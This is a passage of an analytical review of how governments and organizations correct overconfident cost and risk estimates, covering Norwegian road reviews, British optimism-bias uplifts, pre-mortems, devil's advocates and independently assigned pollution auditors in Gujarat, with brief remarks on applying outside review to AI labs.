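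The P50 is a better test of the estimates because it leaves out the reserve. An earlier study of 40 finished projects, described by Odeck and colleagues, found that final costs fell evenly on both sides of the expected cost and that eight projects exceeded the budget. The even split is good evidence that the estimates were not optimistic on average, though agencies may have steered their spending towards the P50 because it was their target. The study had no projects from before the scheme, so it could not show whether estimates had improved.

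Odeck and colleagues made that comparison for roads above the NOK 500 million threshold, using 18 from before 2000 and 22 from after. On average, the earlier roads cost 13 percent more than budgeted and the later ones 11 percent less. The share of roads that went over budget fell from 72 to 27 percent.

A larger reserve would lower all the results by a similar amount, whereas better estimation would bring them closer together. The standard deviation fell from about 22 percentage points to 17, but the earlier figure is also about 17 if one road that overran by 70 percent is excluded. In this small sample, budgets rose but estimation errors stayed about as large as before.

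Odeck and colleagues likewise conclude that accuracy did not improve. They add that the road authority now systematically overestimates its costs. That seems too harsh, because they measure overruns against the P85, a budget meant to hold in 85 percent of cases, which should exceed the likely cost. With a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, roads would have to cost about 18 percent less than budgeted on average for 85 percent of the budgets to hold. They cost 11 percent less, so the reserves were, if anything, slightly too small.

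The reserves still held money that the government could have used to start other projects sooner. The 22 later roads cost about NOK 150 million less than their budgets on average, or some 3.4 billion in total at 2012 prices.

The consultants' estimates were on average 3 percent above the final cost, compared with 11 percent for the road authority's, though the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.07). Odeck and colleagues had expected the authority to be more accurate because it has far more experience with roads. The consultants' figures were about 8 percent lower than the authority's, so by the time of these projects the consultants were not raising optimistic estimates. The authority seems to have become cautious before they arrived. The gap between the agencies' and consultants' estimates also narrowed after the scheme began, as did the gap between CAPE's and the military services'.

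But the consultants' figures would have made worse budgets. If they were also meant as P85s and had a similar spread of errors, more than 40 percent of the roads would have cost more than the consultants' figures. Comparing average errors is a suitable test for a forecast of the likely cost, but not for a budget meant to be enough 85 percent of the time.

Smaller roads are a partial control group because the scheme did not cover them. The figures for roads costing NOK 100 million to 500 million are approximate and come from subtracting the reviewed roads from a broader group that Odeck and colleagues report.

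| Estimated cost (NOK) | Outside review from 2000 | Roads before and after | Average overrun before | Average overrun after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | No | 578 and 304 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 50 to 100 million | No | 35 and 31 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 100 to 500 million | No | 29 and 29 | about 7% | about 1.5% |
| Over 500 million | Yes | 18 and 22 | 13% | −11% |

Overruns on the smallest roads did not change, so the improvement was not general. But the unreviewed roads in the third row improved by five or six points, compared with 24 for the reviewed roads. Odeck and colleagues think the scheme influenced these unreviewed roads too, since the authority estimates and tenders them in the same way as the largest ones. Earlier research by Odeck suggested another cause, a reorganization of the road authority that may have helped its larger projects in particular. Under either explanation,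 the reviewed roads improved by some 18 points more than those in the third row. This is strong evidence that the scheme reduced overruns, but it does not show how much of the reduction came from the consultants' work and how much from budgeting at P85.

The study was funded by Concept, a research program at NTNU that the finance ministry lists among its own measures for better projects. After each review, the consultants must send their figures to a database that Concept keeps, so the figures can be scored later. However, Norway has no general requirement to evaluate finished projects.

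### Costs that rise before the vote

In these statistics, an overrun is an increase over the budget that parliament approved. Suppose a railway is estimated at NOK 2 billion when the Cabinet chooses the concept and NOK 3 billion when parliament votes on it. If it then costs NOK 2.9 billion, it counts as a success, even though it cost NOK 0.9 billion more than the first estimate.

*Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, cites research that found substantial increases over early cost estimates in Norway. These increases matter because the Cabinet may have chosen one concept over another based on the early estimate. By the time the true cost is clear, local governments and ministries have often already committed to the chosen concept.

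The finance ministry tightened the rules in 2017. It asked for better appraisals before QA1 and made the P50 from QA1 the target for measuring costs until QA2. Agencies must keep a log of changes, and a project whose concept or cost changes greatly has to go back to the Cabinet. Because costs are now measured against the QA1 estimate, an agency can protect itself by submitting a cautious one, much as the road authority seems to have done at QA2.

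QA1 may also prevent bad projects, which overrun statistics would not show. Of the 128 projects that Hanssen counts at QA1, 57 went on to detailed planning and the government rejected or shelved the other 71. At QA2, it rejected or shelved 29 of 237. These figures don't separate rejections from postponements or show how often the consultants' advice was the reason.

Politicians can limit the influence of the early review. Large cities negotiate packages of roads, railways and cycle paths with the state, and the one for Oslo covers about NOK 100 billion of investment. Each project in a package still goes through quality assurance, but by then politicians have already made agreements about it. *The Norwegian front-end governance regime of major public projects* (Christensen, 2011) examined two cases and found that the consultants played a mainly supportive role and that political leaders could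 use the scheme to increase their own control.

### Sweden without the outside check

Sweden is a natural comparison for Norway because its government also plans transport twelve years ahead and leaves the detailed work to a state agency. But Sweden has no equivalent of QA2. The Swedish Transport Administration mostly checks its own cost estimates, sometimes with consultants who report to it. A separate agency, Transport Analysis, reviews the cost-benefit calculations. Nobody in the Swedish government has the gatekeeping role of Norway's finance ministry.

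Before the national plan for 2010 to 2021, Swedish planners applied successive calculation, a probabilistic method similar to the Norwegian one, to more than 300 projects. According to *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, later research found that the resulting ranges were much narrower than the variation in actual costs. Replacing a single figure with a probability range therefore does not remove optimism if the planners who want the project also decide how wide the range should be.

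The comparison rests on documents and ten interviews rather than matched cost data, so it can't establish that Norwegian projects then overran less than Swedish ones. Evidence of smaller overruns would make this a good argument for outside review. Swedish auditors and researchers have repeatedly struggled to find reliable figures for final costs, or even a fixed estimate to compare them with. The researchers conclude that Norway avoids overruns largely by setting bigger budgets in anticipation of them, and that some projects in both countries still become much more expensive.

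They also cite a study of how the two countries choose roads. Neither costs nor benefits seemed to influence the choice in Norway, while the ratio of benefits to costs mattered more in Sweden, especially to civil servants. Sweden may therefore be better at choosing what to build, even though Norway has the stricter check on whether a project will stay within its budget.

### Forecasting from past overruns

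Reference class forecasting replaces the outside reviewer's judgment with a record of similar projects. The British Treasury told departments in 2003 to correct their estimates for optimism. The Department for Transport then commissioned *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), which sets out the corrections.

A planner first chooses a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project, and lists how much each one overran. The planner then decides what risk of an overrun is acceptable and adds the matching percentage, known as an uplift, to the new estimate.

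Flyvbjerg used data from 172 past roads to calculate how much planners should add to the estimate for a new one. A road estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million if the planner accepts only a 20 percent risk of overrunning. A hypothetical example shows how the calculation works. If one of ten past roads had cost 5 percent less than its estimate, another had matched its estimate, and the rest had overrun by 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 32, 45 and 70 percent, adding 15 percent to each estimate would have covered the cost of five roads, and adding 32 percent would have covered eight.

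Forecasters can use the method without knowing why past projects overran. If planners habitually forget about drainage, or governments tend to approve projects whose estimates happen to be too low, the past overruns already include the effect, so the method corrects for selection as well as sincere optimism.

Experts disagree about whether it also works against deceit. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of low estimates. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped develop the underlying theory, believed it could work there too, provided an independent agency carried out the check. Park (2021) reports both views in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*.

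A promoter who knows the uplift in advance can cancel it out by submitting a lower estimate. If the honest estimate is £100 million and the uplift is 32 percent, submitting £76 million produces a budget of about £100 million. Promoters can also argue that their project is less risky than others in its class and deserves a smaller uplift. Flyvbjerg's guidance acknowledges that placing a project within its class takes intuition and can itself be too optimistic. It recommends independent appraisal and a local share in the cost of overruns, and warns that a generous budget may weaken cost control.

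### Has the British uplift worked?

Park compared 39 large British transport projects, approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, with the results of an older Treasury review. The average overrun was 38 percent in the review and 5 percent in the newer projects.

The two groups of projects are not very alike. The Treasury's review covered 50 large public procurement projects of many kinds over about 20 years, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways. Park also had to rely on the review's published averages because the government no longer held the records.

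Park also measured the later overruns against budgets that already included the uplift. In a later government dataset, British roads cost 20 percent more than their basic estimates on average. If planners had added 15 percent to those estimates and changed nothing else, the average overrun would have fallen to about 4 percent, close to the 4.7 percent Park found for British roads. The uplift alone could therefore explain the average result, even if planners were no better at estimating than before.

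The median British road did a little better than this and came in 6 percent under budget, which may be explained by ordinary contingency money in the budgets. A few very large overruns pulled the average up again. The worst road cost 176 percent more than its budget, even with the uplift included. An uplift taken from the middle of the distribution of past overruns offers little protection against extreme ones. When Park recalculated the budgets to give each project a 70 percent chance of staying within budget instead of 50 percent, this road was still 150 percent over.

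Park's control group was 68 American projects from the same years. Their planners had relied on Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible costs for each part of a project and adds them up. Seventy percent of the American budgets should have held, but only 53 percent did. Half of the British budgets should have held, and 62 percent did.

With this many projects, the American shortfall is too large to be chance, but the British result is within the range expected from sound P50 budgets. As in Sweden, planners who built a probability range from their own assumptions made it too optimistic. The British figures came from other people's projects and gave about the right odds.

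They did so without being more precise, as British results had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American ones. The two countries also differ in their contractors, laws and funding methods. Park chose the United States because earlier work had found no significant difference between British and American projects, which supports the comparison but does not make the two countries equivalent. When she compared only roads, the difference in average overruns was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. Her data also leave out projects that governments cancelled and cost increases before approval.

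### Which past projects count?

The choice of reference class can change a budget by as much as the optimism it is meant to correct. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), prepared by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, recalculated the uplifts using 977 road projects instead of 172 and 355 rail projects instead of 46.

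| Uplift for | 50% chance, 2004 | 80% chance, 2004 | 50% chance, 2020 | 80% chance, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 20% | 62% |

The middle rail uplift fell by half. Some of the change may come from differences in how the two datasets treat contingency money. The 2004 figure also rested on few projects, only three of them British. For roads, a planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget would raise a £100 million estimate to £132 million using the 2004 data and £147 million using the 2020 data. Using only the 202 British roads in the 2020 data gives £137 million.

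Statistical tests did not settle which of these classes was right. One found no significant difference between British and foreign roads, but three others found one. The consultants recommended the British class for road costs. They advised against using any class with fewer than 20 projects, which rules out a purely British class for rail, bridges or tunnels.

The 2020 figures for earlier planning stages look less solid. At the first outline of a project, the uplift needed for 80 percent certainty is 108 percent for roads, 121 percent for rail, and 123 percent for bridges and tunnels. Each is exactly 61 percentage points above the figure for the final business case, and the middle-stage uplifts are all exactly 17 points above it. Separate measurements of such different projects would be unlikely to produce identical gaps. The consultants seem to have applied the same adjustment to all project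 types at each stage, so we can learn little from these figures about how roads and railways differ early on, when the choice of concept is still open.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally favorable results, with exceptions. Among 420 Turkish public buildings, the method gave the best forecasts before the design was complete, but other statistical methods did better afterwards. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no pressing reason to adopt it because the existing estimates were good.

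Several of the papers examine the choice of class. A broad class such as "roads" contains many projects but mixes country lanes with urban tunnels. A narrow class is more relevant but may contain too few projects for a reliable percentage. In one study of 52 projects, forecasts improved as the class matched the new project on more characteristics, but became less reliable as fewer projects matched. Flyvbjerg has argued that an outside view helps most with projects unlike anything the organization has done before. Those projects are also the hardest to match, and a disaster that has never happened, such as one caused by AI, has no past cases to form a class.

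Supporters have partial answers. The Department for Transport sets standard classes, which limits a promoter's freedom to pick a favorable one, and publishes the curves in its *TAG* workbook on optimism bias. Some researchers give more weight to the most similar past projects, or start from the class forecast and adjust it as evidence about the new project comes in. Some of these combinations have beaten the plain method in tests, but they also bring back some of the judgment the method was meant to replace.

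Another group of critics, led by the construction researcher Peter Love, disputes the diagnosis. They attribute overruns mainly to complexity, changes of scope and honest error, and point out that estimators can also be too pessimistic. On this view, an uplift raises the budget without addressing the causes of overruns. This objection matters to anyone trying to run projects better, but less to someone setting a budget, because an uplift based on past overruns already includes the effects of complexity and changed plans. The uplift would mislead only if the new project differed from the old ones in those respects.

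Correcting forecasts too much can stop worthwhile projects. Cantarelli and colleagues studied 57 hydropower projects built with World Bank finance between 1975 and 2015. They report that reference class forecasts would have stopped some dams that were not worth building, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs, and that the method did not improve the economic performance of the group. Statistics on overruns don't count the worthwhile projects that were stopped, because they include only projects that went ahead.

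### Looking for a comparison group

Norway applied its review to nearly all large state projects, and Britain applied its uplift to nearly all large transport schemes. Neither government kept a similar group of projects under the old rules, so most of the evidence compares earlier projects with later ones. Governments also tend to introduce such rules after unusually bad results, as Norway did after a run of scandals. Some improvement would probably have followed anyway, because unusually bad results are usually followed by more typical ones.

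Comparing projects on either side of Norway's review threshold is a fairer test than comparing recent projects with those of the 1990s. Until 2011, a road estimated at NOK 520 million needed a review and a similar one estimated at NOK 480 million did not. The government then raised the threshold to NOK 750 million, which exempted projects between the old and new thresholds. If the consultants improve the estimates, final costs should be closer to the P50 for projects just above the threshold than for those just below it. Using the P50 for both groups would exclude the reserve from the comparison. Agencies may keep some estimates below the threshold to avoid a review, but an unusual number of projects at NOK 490 million would be a sign of this.

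## Do pre-mortems and appointed critics correct overconfidence?

Norway and Britain correct optimistic budgets from outside the project. An organization can more cheaply have its own staff criticize a plan before it goes ahead. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Managers can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, or a red team to look for its weaknesses. Pre-mortems usually lower people's confidence and seem to help them find more risks, but there is little evidence that they make estimates more accurate. Appointed critics can improve a group's decisions, though people who really disagree seem to broaden its thinking more.

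Pre-mortems and appointed critics don't provide independent challenge if the critics report to the executives who want the plan. They may still improve the internal judgment before an outsider sees it.

### How a pre-mortem works

The usual procedure comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, as set out by Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
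3. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep quiet as impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Someone who raises a doubt in an ordinary planning meeting can look disloyal. A pre-mortem reduces that risk because the leader has asked for criticism and everyone has to supply some. Klein describes a project to give military air-campaign planners new software. One team member, who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting, said in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would not easily fit on some laptops in the field and would take hours to run. The developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been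 reluctant to mention it.

The pre-mortem is therefore best suited to teams whose members feel pressure not to dissent, and perhaps to teams that are sincerely too optimistic. It can do little about a team that understates its risks on purpose, because the members will also know which risks to leave off the list. The cases come from Klein, who invented the method and does not say how many sessions found nothing useful.

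### More reasons and less confidence

A pre-mortem could lead a team to list more reasons for failure, make it less confident, or make its stated probabilities better calibrated. Supporters often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for the others.

Klein's article rests on a single experimental paper, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). They found that people who imagined a future event as having certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein reported this as a 30 percent increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but according to *The premortem*, Collins's short review of the evidence, the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

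Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did test the quality of the reasons. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which sets off a torpedo near its target, to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at spotting the rare, damaging events that planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario.

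This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem finds risks that matter. It comes from only about 20 teams, and nobody had to act on the answers. But the participants did this kind of work professionally, and the panel could compare their lists with what had gone wrong.

The finding that pre-mortems lower confidence has more support. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five methods. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after a pre-mortem as after listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan to have everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Students who did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task.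 Only the pre-mortem group differed from the unrelated-task group, so the effect does not seem to come merely from imagined success raising confidence.

In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and doing one in a group. That sample is too small to show that the two work equally well. If they do, a single reviewer could run a pre-mortem on someone else's plan.

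Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, ran larger tests with 2,345 participants across three preregistered studies and a pilot. People predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then explained an imagined failure. Others explained an imagined success or an outcome that might be good or bad, or skipped this step. The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure also blamed it more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to try to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising their prediction.

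In the sports studies, blaming outside causes may be correct, since a fan cannot affect a basketball game. Doing so is a more serious problem for people running a project, because a team that blames its imagined failure on a supplier's strike has less to change than one that admits it never tested the software.

### When lower confidence is less accurate

Suppose a team gives each of its ten projects an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, then lowers this to 60 percent after a pre-mortem. If six projects finish on time, the pre-mortem corrected the team's overconfidence, but if eight do, the first estimate was right and the new one is 20 points too low. An experiment that measures only the drop in confidence cannot distinguish these cases, and the studies of the epidemic and password plans had no real outcome to check.

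For *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked US lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the minimum result they would count as a win and estimate their chance of achieving it. They later compared the answers with the results in 481 cases. The lawyers gave themselves a 64 percent chance on average and succeeded in 57 percent of cases. Those with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest.

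The researchers asked 212 of these lawyers to give reasons why they might fail before stating a probability, and asked the other 269 only for a probability. Eighteen of the 212 declined to give any reasons. Average confidence was 64.3 percent in both groups, and calibration was no better overall in the group asked for reasons.

The one apparent exception involved only 65 lawyers, who put their chances at 45 percent or less. Those who gave reasons first were well calibrated, while the others won much more often than they had predicted. But the two groups had stated nearly the same confidence, 28 and 26 percent. They differed in how often they won, which a question about possible failure could hardly have changed.

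Correcting everyone in the same direction can make some people less accurate, as those 65 pessimists show. They put their chances of success at about 27 percent on average and succeeded in about 48 percent of cases. Taking 7.5 points off every lawyer's estimate would have made the overall average correct, but it would have lowered the pessimists' average estimate to about 20 percent. The correction would also have been too small for the most confident civil lawyers, who put their chances above 75 percent. Their estimates averaged 81 percent and they succeeded in 63 percent of cases, so they would still have been about ten points too high.

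The lawyers' task differed somewhat from a pre-mortem. They worked alone and explained why they might fail, whereas a pre-mortem tells people that they have failed. That certainty seemed to matter in the epidemic study. Many of the lawyers had also probably already considered the weak points of their case. The results are still a warning, because this is the study with real professional forecasts and known outcomes, and listing reasons did not even lower confidence.

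The lawyers also tended to blame outside factors, the same pattern that Gandhi and colleagues found. Most of the first reasons they named concerned the facts of the case, the judge and jury, or the witnesses. Only 3 percent concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side.

A record of past cases may correct a forecast better than an imagined failure does. In the assignment experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed nearly all of the students' average optimism by making them apply their own past delays to their predictions. The comparison is indirect because nobody in that experiment did a pre-mortem. The two exercises are easy to combine. A team could first look up how its last ten projects went wrong, then imagine that the current one has failed and explain why.

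### Critics who play a part

In 1587, the Catholic Church created the best-known appointed critic, the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. Pope John Paul II reduced the role in 1983. Callard writes in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate* that his pontificate then produced more canonizations than the previous four centuries combined. This suggests that the devil's advocate had restrained approvals, but the same reform also streamlined the rest of the process. A pope who wanted more saints would also have had reason both to weaken the office and to approve more candidates.

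Experiments can separate the critic's effect from that of the other changes. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes experiments she began in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favored a low sum. Each then saw messages that appeared to come from the other three members but that the researchers had written in advance. In one version, everyone agreed. In another, one member argued for a high sum, apparently out of conviction. In a third, that member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

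Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere opponent considered both sides about equally, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original view. Arguing with a devil's advocate seems to have left them more convinced that they were right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who followed the same script whether sincere or playing devil's advocate. Participants facing an advocate either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the script, or knew that it opposed the script. Those who faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those who faced any of the three advocates, and the advocate's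 real opinion made no difference. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they cannot persuade that person to change position.

Nemeth's experiments leave out much of what makes a critic useful. She kept the arguments identical in every version so that only the speaker's sincerity varied. In an organization, someone given two weeks and a mandate to attack a plan may find a flaw that nobody had noticed, and an error in a calculation is real whether or not the critic is sincere. Nemeth also measured thoughts and solutions, not whether a group made the right decision.

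Other research has found that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) cite two reviews for this finding, one of them a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk. They add that the benefit might come from the structure such a procedure gives to the discussion. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because an appointed critic can be better than an unstructured meeting and still be worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees.

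### Real disagreement and its costs

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether real disagreement leads to correct decisions. They had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Every member knew some facts that the others did not, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favorite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began with different favorites did significantly better, even when all the favorites were wrong, mainly because they discussed the facts more intensively. They did better still if one member already preferred the best candidate.

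So a dissenter can help without being right. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) found no such benefit: 12 percent of divided groups chose correctly, compared with 24 percent of united ones. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attributed that result partly to a method that did not reliably produce the intended disagreement.

Disagreement among executives looks less helpful. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on disputes over strategy within top management teams. More disagreement was associated with worse outcomes. It damaged relations among the managers and disrupted how they shared and used information. Poor outcomes may also cause some of the disagreement, since managers of a company in trouble have more to disagree about. But the students in the laboratory had no careers at stake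 and never had to work together again, so the favorable laboratory results may not carry over to an executive team.

One way to reconcile these findings is to seek out people who already disagree and give them a defined role. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more money into a losing course of action. Three-person groups divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Escalation fell when group members started with different preferences and the group also used a devil's advocate. A lab applying this would ask an employee who already doubts a risk rating to write the case against it, instead of assigning the task to whoever is free.

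Members of a red team can believe their criticisms and have time to investigate. An internal red team, such as Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, can examine systems and documents that outsiders rarely see. But its members still depend on the same executives for their jobs. We can also infer little from the role-playing experiments about a group that produces new evidence.

### Pre-mortems in real projects

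The fullest field record comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear complex. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper by EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, covers 39 pre-mortems held there over almost eight years. In sessions of about three hours, participants identified 1,232 risks, with an average of 32 and a maximum of 60 per session. Later in their planning, project teams entered 425 risks in their official registers, and 313 of these (74 percent) had come from the pre-mortems.

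That share overstates the method's contribution, because the pre-mortem came first and got credit for every obvious risk that another method would also have caught. Teams found the other 112 risks only when they went through the project one activity at a time, and EFCOG says that a pre-mortem must not be a project's only risk assessment. EFCOG reports identical percentages of severe, moderate and low risks for both methods. If that is not a copying error, the later reviews were finding serious risks as well as minor ones.

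EFCOG measured success by the number of risks found and the time it took. It did not report whether the projects came closer to their budgets or schedules, or how many of the listed risks occurred. It also repeated Klein's version of the 30 percent figure.

The evidence from defense is a short memo by two practitioners, *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017), which describes using the exercise on US defense strategies. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an external red team that reviewed about two dozen military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon, and he says the team learned something new from every pre-mortem. The memo gives no examples of what changed as a result.

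There seems to be no field evidence that pre-mortems have made budgets, schedules or risk estimates more accurate in defense or public works projects. The before-and-after figures for Norway's roads are weak, but pre-mortems have nothing comparable.

### Making the exercise compulsory

Little is known about compulsory pre-mortems either. Savannah River made them a standard early step for its projects, but EFCOG does not compare these sessions with voluntary ones.

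Pre-mortems would probably lose some of their value if they were mandatory. Klein's procedure works by making criticism welcome, and a rule can't make a leader want to hear bad news. If headquarters counts the risks a team lists, the team can pad the list with generic ones such as bad weather and late suppliers. Klein's procedure also leaves the project manager to decide what to do with the list, and the manager is often the person who most wants the project to go ahead. Klein has since co-written a paper subtitled "The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street", according to Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*.

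Proposing solutions during a pre-mortem can also restore the confidence that the exercise reduced. In the epidemic study, students' confidence rose again after they proposed solutions, and it rose most in the pre-mortem group. That is reasonable if the solutions work. But if a form requires a remedy for every risk, a team can write "monitor closely" beside each one and come away reassured.

Suppose a team plans to open a bridge in June and estimates an 80 percent chance of meeting that date. In the pre-mortem, an engineer points out that nobody has surveyed the riverbed. The team orders a survey, moves the opening to September and estimates a 75 percent chance of meeting the new date. A useful record would contain the original plan and probability, the objection, the change, who approved it and the new probability. If the plan didn't change, even a long list of risks is evidence only that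 the team held the session.

The team has to write down its goal and its forecast beforehand because people misremember them. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues called the lawyers back, 66 percent said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57 percent had achieved the goal they originally stated.

Even a good record would not prove that the pre-mortem caused the change, since plans change anyway and someone might have ordered the survey a month later. An organization with many projects could test this by randomly assigning half of them to a pre-mortem and the other half to an ordinary review of the same length. It could then compare how often plans changed and how well the final probabilities matched the results.

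Keeping a record may make people less candid. Miller and Rosenblum feared that opponents of a strategy would use the list against it, that the results would leak to Congress or the press, and that participants would water down the plan in a futile effort to remove all risk. They therefore held their sessions "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". This protects the speakers, but it means outsiders can't check whether the exercise had any effect. A compromise would be to record each objection and the response without naming who raised it, though in a small team the others will often be able to guess.

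## Does it matter who chooses and pays the outside reviewer?

An outside reviewer chosen and paid by a firm's executives can become as dependent on them as an internal critic is. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and someone checked the auditors' work, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Studies of Italian towns, bond ratings and court experts suggest that selection and payment each matter on their own, although a reviewer hired by the firm may learn more about it.

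### Auditors hired by the plants

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that look strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

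But plants paid an average of only about INR 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about INR 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
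- Auditors received a flat INR 45,000 per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the backchecks earned INR 52,500 per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

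The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges backchecked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

### False reports and actual pollution

The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit for all pollutants together, worked out from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| | According to auditors | According to backchecks | Difference |
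|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants under the new rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported largely invented numbers. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors hired by the plants reported 73 percent of plants just under the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), but the backchecks found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the backchecks found 59 percent. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because making up an acceptable figure was cheaper than measuring a low one.

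Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. For organic matter in wastewater, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter; the legal limit is 30. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11.

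The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed behavior at these plants, where the regulator was most likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

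Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They caution that they followed it for only two years and that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The new rules also did nothing about plants that filed no report, about three in ten each year in both groups.

### Which part did the work?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor paid from a central pool still has a reason to be lenient if plants choose their auditors, and an assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can take a bribe or collect the higher fee without doing careful work.

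There are some clues about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonus was not randomized. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improved accuracy, since audit firms that had recently had a client backchecked became more accurate at plants under the old system.

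Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it had been assigned to the plant than when the plant had hired it. Differences in skill between auditors therefore can't explain the results. The firms knew how to measure pollution properly and did so when the arrangement rewarded it.

A backcheck can expose a false pollution report because anyone with the right equipment can measure the plant's pollution again a week later. There is no similar measurement for checking a lab's judgment that a catastrophe is unlikely. Reviews of AI labs could still use assigned reviewers paid from a pool, but largely without backchecks, and we can't tell from the experiment how well that would work.

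### Changing who chooses

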